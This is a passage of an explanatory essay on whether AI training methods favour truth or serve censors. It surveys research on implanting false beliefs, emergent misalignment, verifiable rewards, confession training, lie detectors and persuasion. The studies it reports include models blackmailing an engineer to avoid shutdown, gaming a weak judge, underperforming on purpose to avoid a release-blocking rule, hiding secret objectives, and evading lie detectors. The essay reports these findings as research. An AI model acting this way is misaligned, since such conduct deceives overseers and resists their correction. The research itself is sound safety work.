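Implanting falsehoods is also becoming easier. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model on documents about thousands of false claims, each paired with a prompt that stated the claim. Anyone could then put a new falsehood in the prompt, and the model would often treat it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the original model did this without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. They wanted the method for safety tests, in which a model might behave differently if it knew it was being tested.

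Beliefs taken from the prompt were weaker under challenge than those from separate training, and blatant falsehoods were again among the hardest to sustain. But models trained separately to believe one false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model that took its falsehoods from the prompt largely kept this ability. An operator who wants a model to be wrong about one subject and reliable about everything else may therefore prefer the cheaper, prompt-based method.

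### When narrow training spreads

Teaching a model falsehoods may also damage its behaviour elsewhere. In one form of this, called emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this by training GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then told some users that AI should enslave humanity. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with none before the training, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how models learn to deny being conscious.

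Training a model to be dishonest in a narrow way can also make it less honest in other ways. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to give occasional false answers. When later asked whether an answer had been false, these models replied correctly only 72% of the time, down from 99%. Guessing would have scored 50%. In the financial advice experiment, the bad training lowered the model's score on the honesty test from 56% to 46%.

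Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on insecure code leads models to seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on incorrect advice leads them to make harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions the proposal that it is easier to make a model bad in general than bad at a single task.

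Good behaviour also spreads, as the experiment with four constitutions showed, so spreading does not in itself favour truth. But an honest developer usually wants honesty to spread to every subject, while a censor wants a model that deceives people about politics and still gives reliable help with engineering. The censor therefore has to do extra work to contain the dishonesty, though someone who wants a model to be malicious in every respect does not.

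The size of this disadvantage in practice is unclear. The experiments used bad code and bad advice, not political propaganda, and refusing to discuss a subject may harm a model's performance less than lying about it. Ball and Hackemann note that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Its developers have evidently made a useful product despite its political refusals.

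Even changing a chatbot's prompt can have unwanted effects, as happened with Grok. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. In 2025, apparently after changes to its system prompt, Grok began to promote claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Another change added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect". Grok then praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and disputed the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

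These events, which Ball and Hackemann again take from press reports, show that steering by prompt can be imprecise. A well-meant instruction can misfire in the same way, so this imprecision does not favour the truth. The extreme answers also drew attention, which helped expose the change. A prompt that made Grok slightly more favourable to one party might have gone unnoticed.

### Whether explained reasons favour better targets

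Giving a model reasons for its rules might favour targets that have good reasons behind them. Anthropic tries to explain its rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with the reasoning.

Askell and colleagues expect judgment backed by a few well-understood rules to carry over to new situations better than unexplained constraints do. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't help. The model might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act that way in other situations.

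In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether training works better when the examples include reasons. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI system had behaved correctly, it still misbehaved in 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

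Examples of Claude advising people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, with only about a twenty-eighth as much training text. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass the test. However, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions to produce the examples that included reasoning, so those examples may have been better in other ways too. Fiction about AI systems behaving well also reduced misbehaviour, and a developer could easily commission stories about AI systems behaving badly.

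The experiment tested only Anthropic's own target. It shows that reasons can make training more effective, but not that good reasons work better than bad ones. A censor can also write a fluent explanation, for example that criticism of the government endangers social stability. No opponent challenges the explanation during this training, so a flaw in it will matter only if it conflicts with something the model has already learned.

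Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to the necessary test by varying the reasons for the rules while keeping the rules the same. They trained a small open model from OpenAI on three constitutions. All three told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses and favour America. The first gave no reasons, and the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third used American interests to justify the rules other than favouring America, saying for instance that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

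All three versions learned to choose the listed cheeses and American companies almost every time. When asked why, the models gave the reasons they had been taught, with one citing its constitution and another citing benefits to America. But the reasons made little difference to the models' scores on tests of honesty, misalignment and ability. Khursheed and colleagues added that "the same recipe could make a model favor any country".

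This result weakens the idea that any explanation improves training, but good explanations may still do so. None of the constitutions gave an ordinary moral reason, such as that harming people makes them suffer. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so small differences would have been hard to detect. An earlier comparison by Li, Wichers and colleagues did find that explaining the values behind a set of rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

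Nobody appears to have run the decisive experiment, which would train models on a well-founded target and a badly founded one, with equally polished reasons for each, and compare how well the models kept to them. The work on implanted facts suggests that a model may resist reasons that depend on blatant errors, such as a false law of physics, but accept those that depend on plausible falsehoods about recent events.

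For questions of value, the model's earlier training may determine how it interprets the reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic replaced a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well, but it has to interpret such a vague principle using the text it learned from. It may therefore favour the views of the good most common in that text, and nobody can easily identify these before releasing the model.

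### Should alignment research stop?

Ball and Hackemann consider but reject the view that researchers might do better to stop improving alignment methods because the methods serve censors as well as everyone else. Libertarian supporters of this view hold that adults should be free to ask for whatever information they want. They compare models to Microsoft Word, which people can use to write extremist pamphlets without anyone expecting Microsoft to inspect every document. They also see some value in ways of evading a model's restrictions, because these let people in repressive countries reach forbidden information, as VPNs do.

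Ball and Hackemann answer that unaligned models also do harm. They cite reports that chatbots have contributed to suicides, and the risk that models could help criminals and terrorists. They expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less supervision. They recommend outside testing, competition between models and public education instead of a halt.

There is also the practical objection that governments and companies already have the basic methods, so a halt would not take them away. It would mainly prevent improvements, which have both good and bad uses. A more accurate classifier blocks bomb-making instructions with fewer mistakes, but it also helps a censor find criticism that a list of keywords would miss.

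Governments can censor AI without alignment methods, as China does by keeping Western models off its market, so some may think that Ball and Hackemann exaggerate the danger. But a ban only removes a source of information, whereas an aligned chatbot can replace it with an official account. China uses both bans and aligned chatbots. The paper does not measure how far such chatbots have changed anyone's beliefs, which is a fair reason to be cautious about the size of the risk. The persuasion experiments show that models can change people's minds with false claims, but those models were arguing for a particular conclusion, and a chatbot that merely declines to answer may have much less influence.

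The same critics point to legal safeguards, such as European Union law, which forbids some forms of manipulation by AI and requires companies to disclose information about their systems. Ball and Hackemann reply that many countries have no such laws, and that the laws work only where a government can and will enforce them, including against foreign models. In the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but it might also protect a company that chose to slant its model's answers.

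## Training rewards that are checked against the world

A developer gives up some of that control when the reward depends on something outside the company, such as whether a proof is valid or an event happens, rather than on a rater's opinion or an opponent's skill. Such a reward can strongly favour true answers, but only on the points that are checked, and only while nobody tampers with the check.

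### Proofs and programs

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs comes close to Alexander's ideal of an argument that can prove only true things. The model gets no reward for eloquence, and a developer who wanted it to prove a false statement couldn't get the proof accepted by hiring raters who favour that statement.

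The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended question. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves out the word "prime" when writing the formal version. A model can then earn the reward by proving that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers, which is trivial. People still have to read the statement to check that it is the right one, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

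Program tests leave larger gaps, because they run a program on only a few inputs. If the tests check a sorting program on three particular lists, a program that just stores the three sorted lists will pass. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a post from a team at OpenAI, explains that if a model has a 10% chance of passing by solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of passing by fooling the referee, training will teach it to cheat. Tests therefore favour correct programs only when a model has a better chance of passing by writing one than by faking one, and that becomes less likely as problems get harder.

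### Paying for honest probabilities

Forecasts have a different kind of referee, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives it. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

loss = (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who reports 80% loses 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which averages 0.16. A forecaster who reports 100% loses nothing if it happens and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.20. The middle column of the table gives these averages.

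| Reported probability | Average loss with accurate records | Loss if a censor always records "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 |

If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the average loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so reporting the true chance is the only way to get the lowest average loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

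Now suppose that a censor keeps the records and declares that the event happened every time. A forecaster who reports 100% receives no penalty, while the honest forecaster loses 0.04 on every question. The same formula now trains models to repeat the censor's version. Training favoured the truth before only because the records were accurate, so anyone who controls the records can change what it favours.

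If the censor records only half of the failures as successes, an event that happens 80% of the time appears to happen 90% of the time, so the best report is 90%. Honest mistakes do less damage. If clerks record one outcome in ten wrongly, whichever way it went, the best report for the same event is 74%. Such mistakes move forecasts towards 50%, but likelier events still get higher probabilities.

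### Learning from resolved questions

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. The model received only information from before a cut-off date, and a separate system determined the outcome from later evidence without access to the forecast. The model made eight forecasts per question, and training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring ones more common, without anyone rating the reasoning itself.

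The researchers compared five strictly proper rules, three of which are shown in the table, and tested each resulting model on 965 new questions. The logarithmic rule sets the reward to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Rule used as the reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
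|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| A rule most sensitive near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped similar forecasts and compared the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened. The typical gap fell from 11 percentage points to about 6 with the Brier reward and 4 with the logarithmic one.

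Training improved the model's accuracy modestly. Events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who gave that figure every time would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the model's lead over this forecaster, from 0.018 to 0.039. That forecaster would also have been perfectly calibrated, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a model knows anything about particular events.

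All five rules are proper, meaning that honest reports earn the best score on average, yet training with them produced different models. A proper rule does not guarantee how close a model will get to honest reporting after a limited amount of training. Most of the rules had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The skill seems to carry over to questions from other sources. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, the trained model beat both its original version and a larger model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that one fairly small model was as accurate as larger leading models and better calibrated. It adds that nobody has tested whether another model, trained on tens of thousands of questions from the news, would do well with real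 money at stake or in tournaments against experts.

A model may also have read the answer to an old question during pre-training, and it gets the same reward for remembering an outcome as for predicting it. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by using questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Its models searched the web, made forecasts and received rewards after the outcomes were known. Eight consecutive days of this training improved their predictions.

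#### Gaps in the scoring

A model that chooses both its answer and its confidence could exploit the Brier score by being wrong on purpose. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.24, while an absurd answer reported with 0% confidence brings no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) deals with this by combining the Brier score with a reward for being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the best answer scores 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average and the absurd one scores 0.

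The penalty for failing to answer also matters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two versions, one with the maximum loss of 1 and the other with a loss of 0.25, which is the loss a forecast of 50% always receives. Under the milder version, a badly overconfident model could do better by giving no forecast.

The largest gap is in how researchers establish what happened. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) required the answer to each question to appear word for word in a news article, so the reward depends on what the press reported. If newspapers repeat a false official claim and never correct it, a model that predicts the claim will get a higher reward than one that predicts the truth. In a country with a controlled press, the same method would train a model to predict propaganda.

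### Rewarding a model for admitting mistakes

Training a model to forecast rewards accuracy, but the model can still make statements that contradict what it has learned. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if its statements are true and honest if they match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that most leading models often lied under pressure. Some researchers therefore train honesty directly, by teaching models to report their own errors and misconduct.

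In *Spilling the Beans*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. The model gave a right or wrong answer to each, then truthfully said whether it was right. The researchers then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told them to keep it secret. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

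This worked only when the admissions matched what the model believed. In one variation, the researchers used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. The honesty about secret objectives mostly disappeared when they taught the model to call its own answers false and the correct answers true, and much of it returned when they taught the model to affirm the wrong answers it believed. A referee who knows the facts but not the model's beliefs may therefore train it to say true things it doesn't believe.

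Weaker obedience may also partly explain the confessions. After training, the model followed its operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. It still pursued its secret objectives as often as before. The researchers had put those objectives in the prompt, so a model that acquired a bad aim during training might not confess to it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids side effects on ordinary work by keeping the honest reporter in an add-on that developers switch on only for questioning.

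#### Keeping the reward after confessing

Barak and colleagues ask a model for a confession after each task and reward the confession only for honesty. Confessing to cheating does not reduce the reward the model got for the task. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time. This is likely because the model can point to exactly what it did.

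One experiment trained a model on writing tasks that required sentences of exact lengths, with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge missed more and more of these failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of its failures. Checking one admitted fault was easier for the judge than searching the whole answer for faults.

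It is unclear how much of this honesty came from the confession reward, because there was no comparison run without it. In tests on other kinds of misconduct, the main change was that the trained model stated its violations outright where it had previously said it was unsure. That is useful, but the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

A model may answer every question on a confession form honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Motives are also harder to establish than actions. In one test, models could do badly on purpose to avoid a rule that would have blocked their release. Some admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that the rule was the reason.

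#### Checking what a model believes

An ideal test of honesty would compare a model's statements with its beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that researchers can sometimes infer what a model treats as true from its internal state. When they can't, honesty has no working definition.

Lie detectors for AI systems are meant to fill this gap, but a poor one can make things worse. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can produce an honest model or one that lies without being caught, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches. Researchers at Anthropic found that specially trained detectors did only slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of lies than ordinary models instructed to look for lies.

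Even testing a detector is difficult, because it requires examples of real lies. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, showed that many models trained to lie for such tests may not believe the opposite of what they say. If a detector finds no lie in such a model's statements, the detector may have failed, or the model may not have been lying.

### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose a model trains on a thousand questions, and the referee judges all of them correctly. The model could learn to say what is true or to say what the referee will accept. Both habits earn full marks, so the reward does not favour either. They lead to different answers only on questions that the referee gets wrong or cannot judge, which is where people would most like to rely on the model. Evans and colleagues thought it "very unclear" whether truthfulness would carry over to such questions.

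The most encouraging evidence comes from censored Chinese models. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked a small Qwen model 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Over ten attempts at each question, its answers included 26% of the relevant facts. After training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects, they included 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

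Training on ordinary conversations also made the answers more truthful, so part of this gain may have come from weakening the censorship rather than from honesty. Some falsehoods remained after every method the researchers tried. The experiment shows that honesty can spread to subjects the training left out, but because the researchers had a list of facts to compare the answers with, it doesn't show that honesty spreads to questions nobody knows the answer to.

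Other evidence suggests that models have no general disposition to be honest or dishonest. For the forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained mid-sized models on plausible but false reasoning. This usually affected the models' other behaviour in almost the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew produced little dishonesty elsewhere. These results conflict with the experiments in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area made it behave badly in many others. If training in dishonesty sometimes fails to spread, training in honesty may also fail to spread.

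*Project ideas* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests hiding the answers to some questions, finding out which training methods still lead models to those answers, and then using those methods in subjects such as philosophy, where there are no known answers to check against. Forecasting suits this well, because researchers can train models on events before a certain date and test them on later ones. Such tests can show that a method is bad, but they can't fully confirm that one is good, because they only use questions that somebody can eventually answer.

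In an interview with Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, proposed training models to work out what is true instead of what a person would say or rate highly. He has been developing mathematical proofs that this would make them honest.

### Who controls the referee

Evans and colleagues wanted society to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which they saw would require someone to judge what is true. They proposed forbidding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. For example, a sales system might claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one kind. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would describe the hat more accurately. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on complaints afterwards.

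They preferred truthfulness to honesty partly because of a loophole they called strategic delusion. If a system gains by saying something false, and inspectors check only whether it believes what it says, its best strategy is to believe the falsehood.

Their main worry was that the certifier could be captured, which would put it in the same position as the censor who keeps the forecasting records. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose early verdicts would serve as precedents. Evaluators might also rely on AI systems that those judges had certified, which would preserve the bias long after the judges left.

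Evans and colleagues suggested several safeguards. Evaluators should base verdicts on evidence rather than precedent and revise them when the evidence changes. Systems should be free to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. For example, a system could say that the Earth seems flat if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Society could have several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones like Wikipedia and prediction markets. Having more bodies makes it harder for one group to control them all, but more likely that some group controls at least one.

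#### Replies to the proposal

In a discussion of *Truthful AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, one reader thought the paper was too optimistic about these safeguards. Prediction markets and open-source software work because people soon find out who was right. No market can settle what causes unequal outcomes between groups of people, and the reader thought little was known about protecting evaluators from capture on such questions. One of the paper's authors largely agreed, but thought some academic disciplines do fairly well on complex subjects.

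The authors' side also replied that most questions people ask, such as whether they will regret renting a flat, have nothing to do with politics, so a moderately biased evaluator would do little harm there. The reader answered that a model trained by a biased evaluator may no longer be trying to tell the truth. It might learn to advance a political agenda by slanting its answers, even on apparently unrelated subjects. The experiments on narrow bad training make this a reasonable worry, though they did not test it.

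Another objection was that official approval could make matters worse by increasing trust. Without standards, people would learn that AI systems talk nonsense and stop believing them, whereas "Ministries of Truth" would certify systems that followed the party line. This objection overestimates how readily people learn. In Jones and colleagues' puzzle experiments, people kept following an adviser that was always wrong unless someone told them the right answers. But approval from a captured certifier could still mislead people who would otherwise have been careful.

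Defenders of the proposal also suggested that standards could be voluntary and that people could choose between competing standards bodies. A critic expected each major ideology to end up with its own evaluators and its own AI systems. Competition would then prevent a single official truth, but people might choose evaluators that agreed with them.

Participants in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a policy roundtable, generally preferred industry-specific rules to a broad duty of truthfulness. They expected American free-speech law to obstruct rules that dictated which sources count as correct. A fixed list of neutral facts would not solve the problem either, because a settled factual question can become a political one. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gives climate change as an example.

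A referee is harder to capture when its critics can repeat its work. Anyone can run a proof checker on their own computer, while checking an official inflation figure takes an independent survey of prices. Forethought adds that people on both sides of a controversial question may agree to give weight to the results of an AI-based method before anyone knows which side it will support. The psychiatrist and the patient in Alexander's parable likewise agreed to take the same medicine. Once the method's results are known, the losing side has a reason to deny that it is reliable.

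## Whether the distinction can guide research choices

People who expect a reliable method to go against them can deny that it is reliable, and they can also refuse to use it. Both responses matter to researchers deciding which methods to improve, because a method that favours the truth does little good if nobody adopts it. The argument for working on asymmetric methods in preference to symmetric ones has four premises:

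1. Methods differ measurably in how much they favour the truth.
2. The difference survives when capable opponents try to remove it.
3. Research effort changes which methods people end up using.
4. People with bad aims cannot simply decline the methods that favour the truth.

If all four are true, a researcher who wants people to have accurate beliefs should work on debate or forecasting rather than target-agnostic training, other things being equal.

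### Measuring which way a method leans

Good experimental evidence supports the claim that methods differ in how far they favour the truth. The table shows roughly how far each class of method does so and what can remove the advantage. The last column covers legitimacy, meaning whether the people who rely on a model can check or challenge the decisions behind its answers.

| Method | Referee | Measured lean | What removes or reverses it | Does it help with legitimacy? |
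|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, written rules and system prompts | The operator's own target | Little or none, though blatant falsehoods are harder to implant | Removing the text that a falsehood contradicts | No |
| Training on approval | Raters, or a model of them | Towards truth if raters can check answers, often towards falsehood if they can't | Harder tasks, or users who want to hear something false | Slightly, if the raters resemble the users |
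| Training and prompting for persuasion | The audience's change of mind | Towards falsehood: 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, against 16% on average | Penalties for misleading strategies | No |
| Truth constraint | The model's own knowledge | About 6 points on a 100-point belief scale | Deleting the instruction, or paltering | No |
| AI debate | A weaker judge who hears both sides | People's accuracy rose by 16 points, while one small model's fell by 25 | Obfuscated arguments, or a judge who favours length | Partly, because objections get a hearing |
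| Proof checkers and program tests | A program | Very strong for proofs, weaker for tests | A wrongly stated question, or too few tests | Partly, because anyone can repeat the check |
| Forecast scoring | Later events | Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165 | Control of the records | Partly, if the records are public |
| Honesty training | Examples of honesty, or a judge of confessions | A censored model gave 73% of the relevant facts instead of 26% | Rewarding statements the model doesn't believe | Partly, because users learn what the operator hid |

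These figures come from different tasks, so a fair ranking of the methods would need one test for all of them. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), Tom Davidson proposed such a test for techniques of persuasion. Researchers would train an AI system to convince people of statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. A second system would identify the techniques the first one used, and a third would learn to recognise them and warn people.

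A technique could serve as a warning if it were three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones. Seeing it would then raise the chance that a claim is false from 50% to 75%. This figure depends on how often liars and honest persuaders use the technique, not on how well it works. For example, an emotional appeal that persuades 60% of listeners whether the claim is true or false is symmetric. But if liars use it in 60% of their arguments, and honest persuaders use it in only 20% because they have better material, its appearance is still a warning. The warning loses its value once liars learn to avoid the technique.

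A procedure may also help in some cases and not in others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of simple procedures for helping people check an AI model's answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The procedures brought no overall advantage, although in one study people shown arguments for both answers judged more accurately when the model was wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, a procedure that raises people's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 2.5 points when the model is right leaves their overall accuracy unchanged. Whether such a procedure is worth using depends on how often the model errs and how much harm an undetected error does.

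### A chatbot built to convince people

It isn't always clear what researchers should measure. In 2025, campaigners released a chatbot meant to convince ordinary people that AI could kill everyone. Visitors entered their age, profession and a question or objection, and the chatbot adapted its reply to them. Its developers had tried to make it use only valid arguments, and thought about a third of its replies were basically perfect. They declined a request to publish the prompts because other people could use them dishonestly.

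A critic responded that anyone with that worry should not have built the tool. Another commenter pointed out that Alexander had been writing about techniques of argument, and distinguished a tool that "could be used for" falsehood from one that "is just as useful for" it. The first test would rule out almost every useful tool, since a liar can use a telephone or a printing press. The commenter added that the chatbot might argue honestly even if someone could easily modify its code to make one that didn't. The reply was that the problem was how easily someone could do this.

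The two sides were judging different things. A valid argument from true premises can't support a false conclusion. Giving a language model a conclusion to defend is a target-agnostic method, because anyone can change the conclusion. The finished chatbot combines the two, so only an experiment can show which conclusions it favours. Researchers could write an equally careful prompt for the view that AI poses no serious danger, and compare how much each version changes people's views. One reader of the announcement asked whether models were better at arguing for one side than the other, but nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

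Even that experiment would not measure a truth advantage, because nobody yet knows whether AI will kill everyone. Researchers would have to use smaller claims with known answers, such as what a particular safety test found. Another campaigner suggested asking people to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction before and after using the chatbot. By this measure, articles and videos had typically converted 30% to 65% of people. The method measures only persuasion, so a campaign for a false claim could score just as well.

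One reader told the chatbot that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded instead of six, and that this was still a very good reason to stop. The chatbot kept arguing for six, even though the reader already agreed about what to do. This suggests that it was defending a fixed conclusion, though a single conversation is weak evidence.

### Opponents who adapt

A detector that exposes liars gives them a reason to change their methods. Davidson expected honest persuaders to use asymmetric techniques whenever they can, because the detector counts these in their favour, and liars to produce arguments that only appear to use them. The truth keeps its advantage as long as the detector can recognise the imitations.

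Davidson suggested training each new generation of models to manipulate people in a secure setting, so that the detector could learn the models' tricks and stay ahead. Developers would release only models without this training. He guessed that this might allow people to supervise systems trained with 100 times as much effective computing power as they otherwise could, but not a superintelligence. A system that understood the exercise might perform badly on purpose to keep its best tricks secret. A detector that looks for manipulative passages would also miss a system that never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. Researchers could look for this by comparing how the system describes different groups across many answers.

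Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported on four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were better than expert humans at changing views on policy and decisions about charitable donations. The humans could match them only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI systems. This greater skill has not consistently favoured either truth or falsehood. When Costello and colleagues tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 moved people by 23 points when it promoted conspiracy theories and 17 when it debunked them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 16 and 25.

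In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo considered whether the truth would win if every side had powerful software for writing arguments. He thought this possible but unlikely, since two decades of internet use and data analysis did not seem to have had that effect. He also expected access to be unequal, because larger movements have more money and data for improving their tools. But he thought people might give the truth an advantage in some areas "by setting the rules of the debate".

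The most useful rule is to settle questions by a method that persuasion can't influence. Eloquence doesn't help a liar get past a proof checker, and no argument made today can change whether a bank fails next year. The liar would have to manipulate the wording of the question or the records instead. In a debate, the judge listens to both sides, so a more skilful liar can do better. The truth therefore has its most secure advantage where a mechanical check or a later event can settle the question, but many of the questions people most want help with can't be settled this way.

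### Whether research changes what people use

Even if some methods favour the truth against skilled opponents, working on them matters only if the work affects what people use. The same assumption underlies a wider policy, differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024) describes as the idea that humanity should slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, give low-emission technologies as an example of how the timing of inventions can limit harm. Such a policy requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and be able to speed up or delay its arrival.

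Reducing risk is a different aim from favouring the truth. *Differential technological development* quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists surveillance, information technology and ways of making people more intelligent among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. Surveillance can help enforce rules against dangerous weapons, but it can also help a government find its critics. A research programme that selected technologies only by how much risk they remove could therefore make censorship easier.

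*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technologies, because they would have to work in every relevant area, for example by blocking every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Truth-favouring methods face a less demanding standard, since a good way of checking forecasts is useful even if nobody finds an equally good way of checking moral arguments. But propagandists can move to subjects where no check exists, so the public as a whole may benefit less than success in one area suggests.

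Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) offers three more specific criteria. "Epistemics" here means how people and institutions form their beliefs. The first aim is to improve AI systems' ability to persuade people of true things relative to their ability to persuade people of anything. The second is to improve AI systems' understanding of the world faster than their ability to build new technologies. The third is to let developers draw on as much of a system's knowledge as the system could use for its own aims.

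The best reason to think these aims need deliberate research effort is that it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone of a claim than whether the claim is true. A company that improves whatever it can measure will therefore tend to build more persuasive systems, without choosing to mislead anyone.

Forethought also advises researchers to avoid improvements that more computing power will soon make obsolete, and work that companies already have strong reasons to do. By these criteria, building a slightly better forecasting prompt is a poor project. Better ones include finding out which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth on questions that are hard to check, and having AI systems write and settle large numbers of forecasting questions.

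Testing a model on events that happened after its training text ends is hard, because websites may update an old article with later information without changing its date. Experiments with people are more urgent, because researchers must run them before the participants learn how events turned out, whereas they can train a new model on old text at any time.

A good method may still go unused. Few institutions have adopted numerical forecasting, although many of its practices are useful. Forethought expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because AI developers already measure performance in numbers and AI systems will eventually have large advantages over human experts. This is a prediction about incentives, and the slow adoption of numerical forecasting by people is evidence against it.

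Researchers' influence may also shrink as AI systems do more of the research. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives the example of software that tracks misinformation. Building it well now takes editorial judgment and knowledge of the subject, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over the development, computing power will matter more, which is "more symmetrically available". An organisation with an agenda could then build an equally impressive tool.

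Early work may have lasting effects because people keep using the tools they trust, especially if those tools recommend themselves. For the same reason, a poor or biased tool that arrives first could be hard to replace. Forethought doubts that delay would help, because some tool will come first in any case. It recommends open systems that outsiders can inspect, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust.

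### Methods that a censor can decline

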